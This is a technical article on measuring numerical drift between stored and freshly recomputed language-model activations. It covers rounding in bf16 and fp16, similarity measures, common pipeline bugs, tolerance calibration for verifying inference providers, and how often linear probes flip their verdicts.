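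In one of those XLNet layers, the average cosine between two randomly chosen tokens was 0.98. If a stored activation and its fresh counterpart had a cosine of 0.98 in that layer, they would be no more alike than two unrelated tokens, even though 0.98 would normally suggest good agreement. A drift figure is hard to interpret without this baseline, which takes almost no computation to get from the stored file.

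Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how far the predicted word probabilities moved. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the models' output most, so a coordinate's share of the cosine is a poor guide to its importance. Still, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites evidence that very large coordinates steer attention and that removing them can degrade a model.

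Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean, or centring, removes the effect of a coordinate that is large but nearly constant. Dividing by the standard deviation also scales down one that is large and variable. In their tests, cosines between standardised vectors matched human judgements of word similarity more closely.

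Measuring drift on standardised activations requires the same means and standard deviations for both runs, preferably those of the stored activations. Centring each run on its own mean would remove any constant shift between them from the comparison. Standardising also magnifies rounding error in coordinates that hardly vary, because it divides them by a tiny standard deviation. The choice between raw and standardised activations depends on whether the aim is to measure how far the vector moved in absolute terms or relative to the differences between tokens.

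*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how badly omitting the centring step can damage a result. The paper studies scores for written explanations of neurons, such as "this neuron responds to pets". Each score measures how well a neuron's activations on many inputs match a list of which inputs contain the concept. The two vectors being compared have one entry per input instead of one per coordinate, but the cosine formula is the same.

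Their test model recognises birds and has neurons trained to detect known concepts, so the correct explanations were known in advance. Cosine similarity mostly ranked correct pairings of neuron and explanation above incorrect ones, with a ranking quality of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. The researchers then added 1 to every activation. They argue that this constant has no functional importance because the next layer could cancel it by adjusting its own constants. The ranking quality for cosine similarity fell to 0.04, while that for Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean, stayed at 0.89.

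Without centring, a neuron with a high average activation seems to match any concept that is present in nearly every input. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on one input out of 100 and 0 on the others. Its cosine similarity is 1 with the correct concept, which is present only in that one input, and 0.1 with a useless concept that is present in all 100. If we add 1 to every activation, the similarity falls to 0.20 for the correct concept and rises to 0.995 for the useless one.

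### Counting representable steps

A third measure counts the steps between the two values of a coordinate, where each step moves to the next representable number. The size of a step is called a unit in the last place, or ULP. In bf16, going from 256 to 258 is one step, and so is the much smaller change from 1 to 1.0078. The count shows directly whether a difference is the size of a rounding error, but it depends on the format. Khatri counted in fp32 steps, and one bf16 step equals 65,536 of those, so a raw count of 196,608 is only three bf16 steps.

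Counting the bf16 steps between two values exaggerates small differences near zero, where floating-point numbers are closely spaced. If a coordinate is 0 in one run and 0.0078 in the other, the two values are 15,360 steps apart, although the difference is negligible compared with typical coordinates of size 1.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B generate answers to 2,000 queries in bf16 and saved the activations at the 2,048th generated token. They then recomputed these activations by running each full text through the model in one call. The exponent, which sets a number's scale, was the same in both runs for 91.5% of the coordinates. For about 0.2% (16,071 coordinates), the exponents differed by 100 or more, meaning the scales differed by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰. These extreme cases come from cancellation, when a layer adds two numbers of nearly equal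 size and opposite sign and the result is exactly zero in only one of the runs.

All but six of the extreme cases were in the smaller half of the coordinates. Among the 128 largest coordinates in each activation, the exponent matched 99.5% of the time. Large coordinates are therefore the most reproducible part of an activation, and they also dominate the cosine, so a cosine over all coordinates tends to make the small ones look more reproducible than they are. A step count has the opposite bias, because harmless near-zero cases can make up almost all of the average count. They hardly affect the median.

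### Neighbours and similarity tables

The measures so far compare one activation with its counterpart. Some analyses, such as clustering texts, depend instead on how the activations of many texts are arranged relative to one another. Individual vectors can move without changing this arrangement, and very small movements can disrupt part of it.

Nearest-neighbour overlap tests whether the local arrangement of activations has changed. For each text, it compares the ten texts with the closest activations in the stored run with the ten closest in the fresh run. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of neighbours in common, while *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes the Jaccard version, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct texts in the two sets combined. If one of the ten neighbours changes, the first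 version gives 0.90 and the second gives 9/11, or 0.82.

A text's set of ten nearest neighbours changes only when another text crosses the boundary between tenth and eleventh place. According to Shi and colleagues, this cannot happen if the gap between the tenth and eleventh distances is more than twice the largest change in any distance from the first text. In a larger collection, the ten nearest texts are closer and the gaps narrower, so the same drift swaps more neighbours. Overlap figures are therefore comparable only for the same number of neighbours and the same collection size. Overlap also misses any change that keeps the distances in the same order, such as doubling every activation.

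Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, tests the overall arrangement. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to compare separately trained networks. The linear version has three steps:

1. Centre the activations of each run.
2. For each run, make a table of a · b for every pair of texts.
3. Treat each table as one long vector and compute the cosine between the two.

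CKA is therefore also a cosine, so the approximation 1 − e²/2 applies to it too. If the table changes by 2%, CKA is still about 0.9998.

CKA also weights high-variance directions heavily. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that if a change affects only one direction in the data, its effect on CKA grows with the square of the variance along that direction, so changes along low-variance directions barely affect the score. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), researchers removed directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starts. CKA reached that threshold only after they had removed 97% of the directions, by which point a probe's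 accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

With too few texts, CKA is close to 1 even for unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses this bias and a corrected formula. For two sets of random activations with D coordinates and N texts, the expected CKA is about D/(D + N), or about 0.98 with 4,096 coordinates and 100 texts.

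Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, classify similarity measures by the transformations they cannot detect. CKA does not change if the coordinates are reordered or the whole collection is rotated. This is useful for comparing two different networks, where the order of the neurons is arbitrary. But stored and fresh activations come from the same network, so coordinate 17 in one should match coordinate 17 in the other. If a faulty script shuffled the coordinates in the stored file, CKA would still be exactly 1, but every probe trained on that file would fail on fresh activations.

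### Drift in three models

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri applied all these measures to the same set of runs. The runs used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, bf16 and fp16. The texts were 10,662 sentences from film reviews, 5,159 text messages and 817 questions. Khatri saved activations at four depths (after the third layer and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through the model) and four positions (the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens).

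Most comparisons changed one setting and held the rest fixed, including the GPU. In fp32, the two 8-billion-parameter models did not fit on the main GPU and had to run on a different one, so comparing fp32 with a 16-bit format for those models also changes the GPU. Gemma has no usable results in fp16.

The table gives the median relative error at the last prompt token, where both runs had read identical text.

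| What changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | – |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| fp32 to fp16 | 0.16% (and GPU) | 0.11% (and GPU) | – |
| fp32 to bf16 | 1.0% (and GPU) | 0.85% (and GPU) | 0.44% |

By the formula above, the bf16 errors correspond to cosines between 0.9999 and 0.99999. Rounded to three decimals, these would be 1.000, the same as for the fp32 runs of Llama and Qwen, in which nearly every activation was identical to the last bit.

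The drift is nearly eight times smaller in fp16 than in bf16. Rounding error would shrink by about that much, because fp16 has three more fraction bits, which makes its steps 2³ = 8 times finer.

For Gemma, changing the batch size made 11% more difference than switching from fp32 to bf16. This can happen because two bf16 runs each have their own rounding errors, while an fp32 run has hardly any. If the errors in the two bf16 runs were independent, the runs would be about 41% further from each other than either is from the fp32 run (a factor of √2). The smaller figure suggests that the two runs share some of their errors. Khatri treats the result as specific to one model of one size, which seems right given the narrow margin.

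The near-equal distances between batch sizes also suggest that a larger batch does not push activations in a consistent direction. If it did, the distances would add up. The pattern held in all 224 cases tested in the 16-bit formats. At the prompt, assuming equal distances gave a median error of 1.5%, compared with 50% for assuming that they add up. The deeper layers were typically only 1.6 times noisier than the third, although the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 6.4. Neither the length of the activation vector nor the length of the text was a useful predictor of the relative error.

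Rounding noise tends to be larger along the directions in which activations vary more. Khatri measured drift along the 50 highest-variance directions of each model's activations and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between drift and variance. A probe that reads a high-variance direction is therefore exposed to this noise. If its classifications rarely change, as a later section describes, the reason must be that its scores usually lie far enough from the decision threshold that the noise doesn't push them across.

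At the prompt, one measure of arrangement, CKA, was at least 0.995 in every comparison, but another, the ten-neighbour Jaccard overlap, was 0.95 in bf16, in samples of up to 1,500 texts. An overlap of 0.95 is what we would see if slightly more than a quarter of the texts had one of their ten neighbours replaced. In fp16 the typical overlap was 0.99, and the lowest value in any prompt comparison was 0.70. Smaller neighbourhoods were less stable, with an overlap of 0.942 for five neighbours and 0.959 for fifty. A method that relies on the few nearest examples is therefore more exposed to drift than one would expect from the high CKA.

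Relative error and CKA can rank models differently. When only the batch size changed in bf16, Gemma had the smallest relative error of the three models but also the lowest median CKA, 0.9988 against 0.9999 for the other two. A likely reason is that Gemma's very large coordinates lengthen its vectors, which makes the relative error look small, while the centring step in CKA removes any constant part of those coordinates. Khatri does not test this explanation, but standardised relative errors for the three models would show whether it is correct.

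### Why the average is not enough

A mean over many tokens can hide a few with large errors. If 999 tokens have a cosine of 0.99995 and one has a cosine of 0, the mean is 0.99895. This looks like uniform drift of about 4.5%, although no token drifted by that amount.

Khatri's generated texts show the same problem on a larger scale. At the 20th generated token in bf16, the relative errors after the third layer formed two groups. About 74% of the texts had errors below 3%, mostly around 0.3%. Another 24% had errors around 100%, because the two runs were processing different tokens. Only 1.5% fell in the gap between 3% and 32%. The mean would be roughly 25%, which is inside that gap and far from the error of almost every text. CKA also reduces the whole sample to one number. Its median fell to 0.64 at that position, and from that figure alone we can't tell whether every text had changed moderately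 or a quarter of them had changed completely.

Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem when checking generated tokens instead of activations. They simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the top two candidates, ignoring the model's scores. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could not distinguish the bug from harmless differences between GPUs using the average score per token, but they could using summaries that gave more weight to rare, large deviations.

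Ong and colleagues set separate limits for the mean and the median in their check. A report on stored activations can give the median, the 99th percentile and the largest relative error for each layer and token position in little more space than a mean. The largest error also identifies a particular token, which can then be examined for a changed input, a switched expert or a padding mistake.

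## Setting up the comparison and telling rounding from a mistake

A 1% relative error between stored and fresh activations may well be ordinary bf16 rounding, and a 14% error probably isn't, but the size of the error alone doesn't identify its cause. Finding the cause takes a few more runs: two identical ones to measure how much the activations vary between runs, several that each change one setting, and some in fp32, where rounding error almost disappears but most programming mistakes remain.

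### The comparison in five steps

1. Load the same weights and feed the model the saved token ids, the whole numbers that stand for tokens. Read the activations at the same layer, the same point within the layer and the same position.
2. Run this fresh pass twice with identical settings and measure how far the two runs disagree. That disagreement is the replica floor.
3. Measure how far the stored activations lie from a fresh run, using the same measure on the same tokens.
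4. Change one setting at a time, such as the batch size, and record how far each change moves the activations.
5. Repeat the comparison in fp32 on a small sample.

Saved token ids are safer than saved text, because tokenizing the text again may add a start marker or apply a newer prompt template. "The same layer" also needs a precise definition. A reply in the forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* lists details that a record of activations should give. Some software counts the embeddings, the vectors looked up for each token before the first layer, as layer 0, and some applies a final normalisation before returning the last layer. The reply also distinguishes two activations that are easy to confuse. In the chicken example, the model predicts " road" from its activation at "the", while the activation at " road" exists only after that token is fed back in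 as input. In a small check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of activation was only moderate.

Matteson's study of re-feeding is a good model for the second and third steps. The first pass resumes generation from the saved cache, the second repeats the same requests, and the third re-feeds the text. Disagreement between the first two passes is the floor, and only disagreement above it is attributed to re-feeding. Matteson also checked that each pass ran as intended. The number of tokens the server reported taking from the cache matched the expected number at all 3,829 points tested. Before re-feeding, Matteson cleared the cache and confirmed that the clearing had worked, since a failed reset would have turned the third pass into another resumed one. Finally, Matteson switched to batch-invariant kernels. All three passes then matched exactly, so a bug in the test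 software had not caused the disagreement.

On a single machine, the replica floor is often exactly zero because identical calls usually give identical bits. Even then, a difference from the stored file can come from rounding rather than a mistake. If the original run used another batch size, the fair benchmark is the effect of changing the batch size, which step 4 measures. The floor is the right benchmark only when the fresh run copies every setting of the original.

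Step 4 can include the program that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares five such programs with Hugging Face's transformers library and measures numerical error only on the tokens before the first mismatch, so that differences in the text don't inflate it. For most of the programs, the typical error in the log-probability of the top token was below 0.01. Even so, the output of Llama-3.1-8B under Ollama diverged as early as the 12th token on GPQA, a difficult question set.

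The fp32 step works because higher precision reduces rounding error but leaves most mistakes unchanged. In Khatri's Gemma runs, changing the batch size moved the activations about ten thousand times less in fp32 than in bf16. A script that reads the wrong layer would be just as wrong in fp32. Ideally, both the original script and the new one run in fp32. If the original script is lost, we can still compare the stored bf16 file with a fresh fp32 run, and the two should differ by about the amount expected from bf16 rounding.

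A difference that vanishes in fp32 may still be a fault. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved bug reports about wrong output from SGLang and vLLM, another program for running language models. They attributed about 19% of them to numerical precision alone. In another of their examples, vLLM kept a running sum in bf16, and rounding errors accumulated until the results of the model e5-mistral-7b-instruct no longer agreed with Hugging Face's.

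### Why a perfect repeat says little about the stored file

Suppose the original run used batches of 4 and both fresh runs use batches of 8. The fresh runs may agree to the last bit while both differ from the stored file by about 1%. Their agreement shows that the new computation is repeatable, but not that it reproduces the old state. Matteson notes that the replica floor likewise measures how consistent the resumed passes are with each other, not how faithful they are to the original generation.

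Mistakes can also be exactly reproducible. A user's *Bug Report* about Google's Gemma 4 describes an image prompt for which the model correctly listed red, yellow, green and blue squares, but returned a caption-like list of rectangles when seven padding tokens were added on the left. Two releases of the transformers library produced the same wrong numbers bit for bit. Text-only prompts were unaffected at every padding length the user tried. The user had not yet established whether the trigger was the seven padding tokens or the total length of 289 tokens.

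Two identical runs would never have exposed this fault, whereas running the text once alone and once in a padded batch did.

### How far above the floor is too far

*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a paper on detecting hardware errors in matrix multiplication, explains why floating-point checks need a tolerance. In integer arithmetic, a correct result matches its check exactly, so any mismatch is an error. In floating point, healthy hardware also produces mismatches, and a tolerance below their usual size causes constant false alarms.

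People who choose a tolerance by hand tend to make it much too loose. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) replaces hand-picked values with 1.5 times the 95th percentile of a correct kernel's errors, which made the typical tolerance 100 to 200 times tighter. The new limits caught 82.4% of 2,467 runs of faulty kernels, 9.3 percentage points more than the old ones, but also wrongly flagged 20 of 1,882 correct runs.

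Gu and colleagues express the error as a ratio, which makes a single limit usable across layers and formats. They run a trusted implementation in fp32 and treat its activations as the truth. They then divide the error of the implementation under test by the error that the trusted one makes in the low-precision format:

error ratio = ‖tested − fp32 reference‖ / ‖low-precision reference − fp32 reference‖

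If the trusted model in bf16 is 1% away from its fp32 version, a tested model that is 1.1% away from that version has a ratio of 1.1, and one that is 14% away has a ratio of 14. In their measurements on correct components, the 99th percentile of the ratio never exceeded 1.41, in bf16 or in an 8-bit format. Components with a known bug scored between 3.13 and about 1,094. The limit of 1.5 is between these two ranges, and raising it to 2.5 barely changed how often the system found the faulty component. The bugs were all ones the team could reproduce and trace to the model's code or kernels, so subtler faults may well score lower.

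For stored activations, the saved file replaces the tested implementation. Computing the ratio requires only two fresh runs, one in fp32 and one in the original format.

Another way to estimate harmless error requires only the trusted program. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) look for bugs in software that trains a model across many GPUs. They run a single-GPU version twice, adding random changes about the size of one rounding error to the input the second time. The distance between the two runs at each layer shows how much the model amplifies rounding, and it closely tracked the error of a correct multi-GPU program. Their mathematical analysis predicts that this error grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of layers, provided no layer greatly magnifies small changes. They prove that condition only for newly initialised transformer layers, so for a trained model it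 is better to measure the growth than to assume it.

### Where the error appears

The position and layer of an error often identify its cause. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a changed token can't affect the activations before it. If stored and fresh activations agree until the 30th token and disagree from there on, the 30th token is the first one to check. A change in the chat template, the text that software wraps around a user's message, produces this pattern. For example, the Llama-3.2 template includes a date, which can change between runs.

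A missing start marker shifts every token by one position, so a comparison by position matches each token with its neighbour, and the relative error can be around 100%. Realigning the tokens makes the embeddings match in a model such as Llama, but the later layers still differ because tokens can no longer attend to the marker. Gu and colleagues traced a drop in Gemma 3's mathematics scores under vLLM to this omission. It is also easy to add the marker twice. The *Gemma 3* guide from Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, warns users to remove the marker from their prompts because the software adds one automatically.

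An off-by-one layer index affects all tokens in much the same way. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so neighbouring layers can be similar enough that the error looks like heavy drift. Comparing the stored vector with the fresh activation at every layer reveals the error, because an adjacent layer will match to within rounding.

Confusion about normalisation leaves a pattern across coordinates. After dividing an activation x by its root-mean-square size r, the model usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight g:

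yᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / r

If the file holds x and the fresh run returns y, the ratio yᵢ/xᵢ is gᵢ/r. Between tokens, only the factor 1/r changes, and it is the same for every component. If all the weights gᵢ were equal, the cosine would be exactly 1, and the mistake could be detected only from the vectors' lengths.

Folded weights can cause a similar mismatch. Some interpretability libraries, including TransformerLens, can merge g into the next layer's matrix when they load a model. The normalised activation is then xᵢ/r, which differs from the unfolded version by the factor gᵢ, and this factor is the same for every token. Libraries may also subtract the mean from each activation, which shifts all of a token's coordinates by the same constant. In both cases the activations differ by more than rounding, but the logits, or at least the probabilities, still agree to within rounding.

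Other faults depend on the length of the text or on the cache. One version of vLLM applied Gemma 3's sliding window, which restricts attention to recent tokens, to every layer instead of only some. Gu and colleagues report that accuracy on a common-sense test fell by nearly 30% and that developers misdiagnosed the problem for months. The fault should not have affected texts shorter than the window, so a check on short sentences would have missed it. Unsloth's *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide* describes a fault that appeared only with the KV cache switched off. Some layers of Gemma 4 reuse keys and values from earlier layers, which were available only through the cache. The model answered "What is 1+1?" correctly with the cache and produced gibberish without it. The logits differed by up to 48.9 until a repair made them match exactly.

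| Fault | Where the difference appears | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or doubled start marker | At every position; token lists differ in length by one | Print the first few token ids |
| Changed chat template | From the first changed token onwards | Compare all token ids |
| Off-by-one layer index | At every token, by a similar amount | Compare the file with every fresh layer |
| Before or after normalisation | In vector lengths, with a fixed pattern across coordinates | Apply the normalisation by hand |
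| Folded weights | In activations but not in predictions | Reload the model without weight processing |
| Another model revision | From the first changed layer onwards, in fp32 too | Compare fingerprints of the weight files |
| Padding or mask error | Only in padded texts, perhaps at one length | Run the text alone without padding |
| Cache error | From the first layer that misuses the cache | Switch the cache on and off |
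| Overflow | As infinities or undefined values | Count them before computing any distance |

The error from an early fault can shrink in later layers. Jiang and colleagues studied a program that looked up the wrong embeddings when it split the model across GPUs. The error was about 100 times bf16's rounding unit in the first few layers, but later layers, which were correct, removed much of it. A file that stores only a late layer's activations may therefore understate an early mistake.

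Gu and colleagues look for the earliest component after which the error ratio stays high, because a spike that immediately disappears usually means that their script paired the wrong arrays. Jiang and colleagues go further and overwrite the input of every component with identical numbers in both programs. This stops errors from spreading between components, so only the faulty component's outputs differ. Their method found the embedding bug in 54 seconds, whereas a 3% discrepancy took 6 hours and 40 minutes to appear in the training curves.

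### A worked case: cosine 0.99 in bf16

Suppose a team saved bf16 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, recomputed them in bf16 from identical token ids, and found a median cosine similarity of 0.99. By the formula in the previous section, the relative error is about √(2 × 0.01), or 14%. Changing the batch size typically moves bf16 activations by about 1%, so this error is about 14 times larger than that change would explain. Errors from independent sources add as squares, so ordinary rounding would account for only about 1/14², or 0.5%, of the squared difference.

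Khatri's full distribution supports the same conclusion. In the bf16 batch-size comparisons, every prompt activation taken just after the third layer had a relative error below about 3.2%. Deeper layers were sometimes several times noisier, so rounding could conceivably explain a single extreme token there, but it is a poor explanation for a large median error across a whole file.

The team should therefore look for a fault first. The 0.99 is a median, so at least half the tokens are affected, whereas a few badly wrong tokens could have produced a mean of 0.99. If a sweep over layers shows that the vectors labelled "layer 16" match the fresh layer 15 with a cosine of 0.9999, then one script counted the embeddings as layer 0 and the other did not. If no layer matches, the team should next check the vectors' lengths and the weight files, and run both scripts in fp32.

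The presumption is weaker if one of the runs used an 8-bit format or if the model is a mixture of experts, where a rounding difference can send a token to another expert.

### When the format cannot hold the numbers

Gemma-3-4B in fp16 shows why it is necessary to check for undefined values before computing any distance. Gemma's activations are too large for the format. Khatri cites community reports that attribute this to the way the model scales its embeddings, together with large weights in its normalisation steps. Khatri saved five arrays at each token position (activations at four depths and the logits). With every dataset and batch size, only the activations after the third layer were finite, and the other four arrays consisted entirely of NaN ("not a number").

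The surviving 20% was only partly usable. The third-layer activations at generated tokens were finite, but the model had chosen those tokens from undefined logits, so the text was meaningless. Khatri discarded every comparison that involved Gemma in fp16, including 96 of the 864 probes. In Khatri's earlier exact rerun of the probe experiment, the 1,440 accuracy figures that depended on this configuration had matched too.

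Automatic checks can miss such values, because any comparison with NaN counts as false. A script that raises an alarm when the relative error is greater than 10% won't raise one when the error is NaN. Averages that skip undefined entries hide them as well.

The problem is most likely on older hardware. Unsloth found infinite activations in Gemma 3 on Nvidia's T4, V100 and RTX 20 series GPUs, whose tensor cores support fp16 but not bf16. Its fix includes keeping intermediate activations in bf16.

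### Calibrating a tolerance on honest runs: DiFR

Customers who pay a company to run an open model face a similar problem when they want to check that the company hasn't substituted a cheaper, compressed version, because even a correct rerun seldom gives identical numbers. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues proposed DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", which sets the tolerance for differences by measuring runs known to be correct.

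The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with up to 512 generated tokens each. The reference ran in bf16 under vLLM on one H200 GPU. The correctly configured variants used four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or Hugging Face's software. The main faulty versions compressed the weights to 4 bits, compressed the KV cache to 8 bits, raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 (which makes unlikely words slightly more common), or used the wrong random seed.

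A verifier then processed each finished text in one call under the reference settings and scored every token in two ways. The first score is the distance between the activation fingerprints from the previous section. The second needs only the text: the verifier works out which token it would have picked with the agreed random seed and measures the margin by which that token beats the provider's choice, which is zero if they are the same. The researchers averaged scores over batches of tokens, set the threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half.

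The table shows how well each score separated honest from faulty batches for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the verifier allowed at most 1% false alarms. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than guessing.

| Fault | Activation fingerprints, 16 tokens | Chosen tokens, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.507 | 0.498 |
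| Wrong random seed | 0.506 | 1.000 |

Activations carry far more evidence per token than the text does. Fingerprints needed only four tokens to detect the 4-bit weights perfectly, while the text-only score needed about 1,000. The fingerprints failed on the temperature and the seed because these settings affect only which token the sampler picks, not the activations for a given text.

With no limit on false alarms, however, the fingerprints seemed to detect the wrong seed from a single token, with a score of 0.85. The honest pool mixed several GPU arrangements, whereas every faulty run used a single H200. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a classifier can pick up such hardware differences, which probably explains the result. This is a good reason to change one factor at a time.

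Whoever sets up the comparison also has to decide which runs count as correct. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1% of tokens under Hugging Face's software had a margin of 2.26 or more. The corresponding figure was 0.10 for four H200s under vLLM, 0.52 for the compressed cache and 1.35 for the 4-bit weights. By this measure, the supposedly correct Hugging Face implementation was further from the reference than the model with 4-bit weights. The two models without experts showed no such gap. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the main pool for Qwen3-30B-A3B and argue that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

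A wide pool makes small faults harder to detect. With A100 and H200 runs pooled, the averaged text-only score did not reveal the higher temperature in Qwen3-30B-A3B even after 10,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal it. As a cheaper alternative to a pool, the researchers suggest comparing one reference run with one run that has a deliberate change, such as the 8-bit cache, and using the difference between them as the largest the user will tolerate.

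A stored file can be checked by recomputing a sample of its texts under each acceptable configuration and seeing whether the file's errors fall within the range those runs produce. Applying the same test to a deliberately wrong run, such as one with 4-bit weights, shows whether the test can detect a real fault.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the text-only score on five public services that offered Llama-3.1-8B. Groq scored close to the bf16 reference, and SiliconFlow resembled an 8-bit model, as advertised. The other three diverged more. They inspected the prompts for two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, and found an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the divergence.

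## Checking classifiers that read activations

Ordinary rounding can change a probe's classification only for examples close to its decision boundary. How close they must be depends on how much of the rounding error lies along the one direction the probe uses, which neither cosine similarity nor relative error measures.

### When a verdict flips

A linear probe multiplies an activation x by a list of learned weights w and adds a constant b. The verdict is positive if the result is above zero:

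score = w · x + b

If we rescale w and b so that w has length 1, the absolute value of the score is the distance from x to the decision boundary, called the margin. A fresh activation x + e has the score w · x + b + w · e, so the error e affects the score only through w · e, its projection on the probe direction. The classification flips if w · e has the opposite sign to the original score and its absolute value is larger than the margin.

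Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and length 100, and the relative error is 1%. The error then has length 1. If it pointed straight at the boundary, it would flip every example with a margin below 1. If it is equally likely to point in any direction, its squared length spreads evenly over 4,096 directions, and its projection on any one of them has a standard deviation of √(1/4,096) = 1/64, or about 0.016. The projection nearly follows a normal distribution, which gives these chances of a flip:

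| Distance from the boundary | In standard deviations | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.064 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 26% |
| 0.03 | 1.92 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | below 1 in 10 billion |

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives the general rule that random noise must be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary before it changes a classification, where d is the number of dimensions. Here √d is 64, so an example 0.1 from the boundary keeps its classification until the error's length approaches 6.4, a relative error of 6.4%. The rule also applies to probes with hidden layers if their boundary is nearly flat around the example.

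### Why real noise can be worse

Rounding error does not spread evenly. In Khatri's data it was larger along the directions in which the activations themselves vary more, and a probe that separates two classes may well read one of those directions. The formula for uneven noise comes from Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. If a share λᵢ² of the error's average squared length falls along direction uᵢ, the projection on the probe direction has the standard deviation

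‖e‖ × √(Σ λᵢ² (uᵢ · w)²)

With even noise, every share is 1/4,096, and the formula gives 1/64 again. If half of the squared length instead falls evenly on 50 directions, and the probe direction lies within those 50, the share along the probe direction is 0.5/50 = 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.1, more than six times larger, and the example 0.1 from the boundary flips 16% of the time.

Greater noise along a direction may not flip more of a probe's predictions if the scores are also more spread out, because fewer examples then lie within a given distance of the boundary. If the error along every direction were 1% of the data's standard deviation in that direction, the risk of a flip would be about the same whichever direction the probe read. The risk is highest when a probe reads a direction with a lot of noise and little variation between examples.

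Anyone who has both sets of activations can skip these assumptions, compute w · (fresh − stored) for each example, and compare the result with the example's margin. Many probes, including Khatri's, standardise their input. For these, both sets of activations need standardising first, using the means and standard deviations saved with the probe.

For small noise, the expected share of verdicts that flip is about 0.8 × the standard deviation of the projected noise × the density of scores at the boundary, so halving the noise halves the share. If 1% of examples lie within 0.1 of the boundary on either side, the density is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and a standard deviation of 0.016 flips about 0.06% of verdicts.

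### Probes on prompts

Khatri trained each probe on activations from batch size 4 in one number format, then applied it unchanged to activations from the other batch sizes and formats. The probes were either linear (logistic regression) or small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. They classified film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or not spam. Excluding the unusable Gemma runs in fp16, the study covered 768 probes and 5,568 transfers. Each transfer compares a probe's accuracy under a new configuration with its accuracy under the configuration it was trained on.

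At the last prompt token, 74% of transfers left accuracy unchanged. The largest change was 0.47 percentage points, a net difference of five reviews out of 1,066. Accuracy fell in 178 of the 365 transfers where it changed, so the new configurations did not make the probes systematically worse.

To count individual flips, Khatri took probes trained on final-layer fp32 activations and applied them to both runs of each pair. At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts differed, or about one in 1,300. Changing the batch size flipped 0.143% of verdicts in bf16 and 0.018% in fp16, a ratio of 7.9. The drift was 7.7 to 7.8 times larger in bf16, so the flip rate grew in proportion to the drift, as the formula predicts. The match is a little less exact than it looks, because only the bf16 figure includes Gemma.

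In fp32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts, including those on generated text. These verdicts come from 1,870 texts, each counted for three models, three probe designs, three pairs of batch sizes and four token positions, so they are much weaker evidence than verdicts on 201,960 separate texts would be. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reports the same result for a different kind of model, Laya, which has 421 million parameters and answers a question by picking one of several named options. Running Laya in fp32 at batch sizes of 1, 4 and 64 changed none of its 2,294 decisions.

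Khatri had already studied batch size with Dun Li Chan in *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?* (2026), which reproduces safety probes across several model families. According to Khatri, that study found that batch size left prompt activations largely unperturbed. The later study found the same for prompts, and it also covers generated text and counts individual verdicts. The two studies share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent, but the earlier one concerns detecting harmful content, which is closer to how developers use probes than classifying film reviews is.

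### Probes on generated text

A probe's output on generated tokens depends on which tokens the model produced, and those can differ between runs. The table gives the share of predictions that flipped at each position and the average change in accuracy on the same examples. Each row covers 488,070 pairs of predictions.

| Token the probe reads | All pairs | Same tokens in both runs | Diverged tokens | Accuracy change (points) |
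|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
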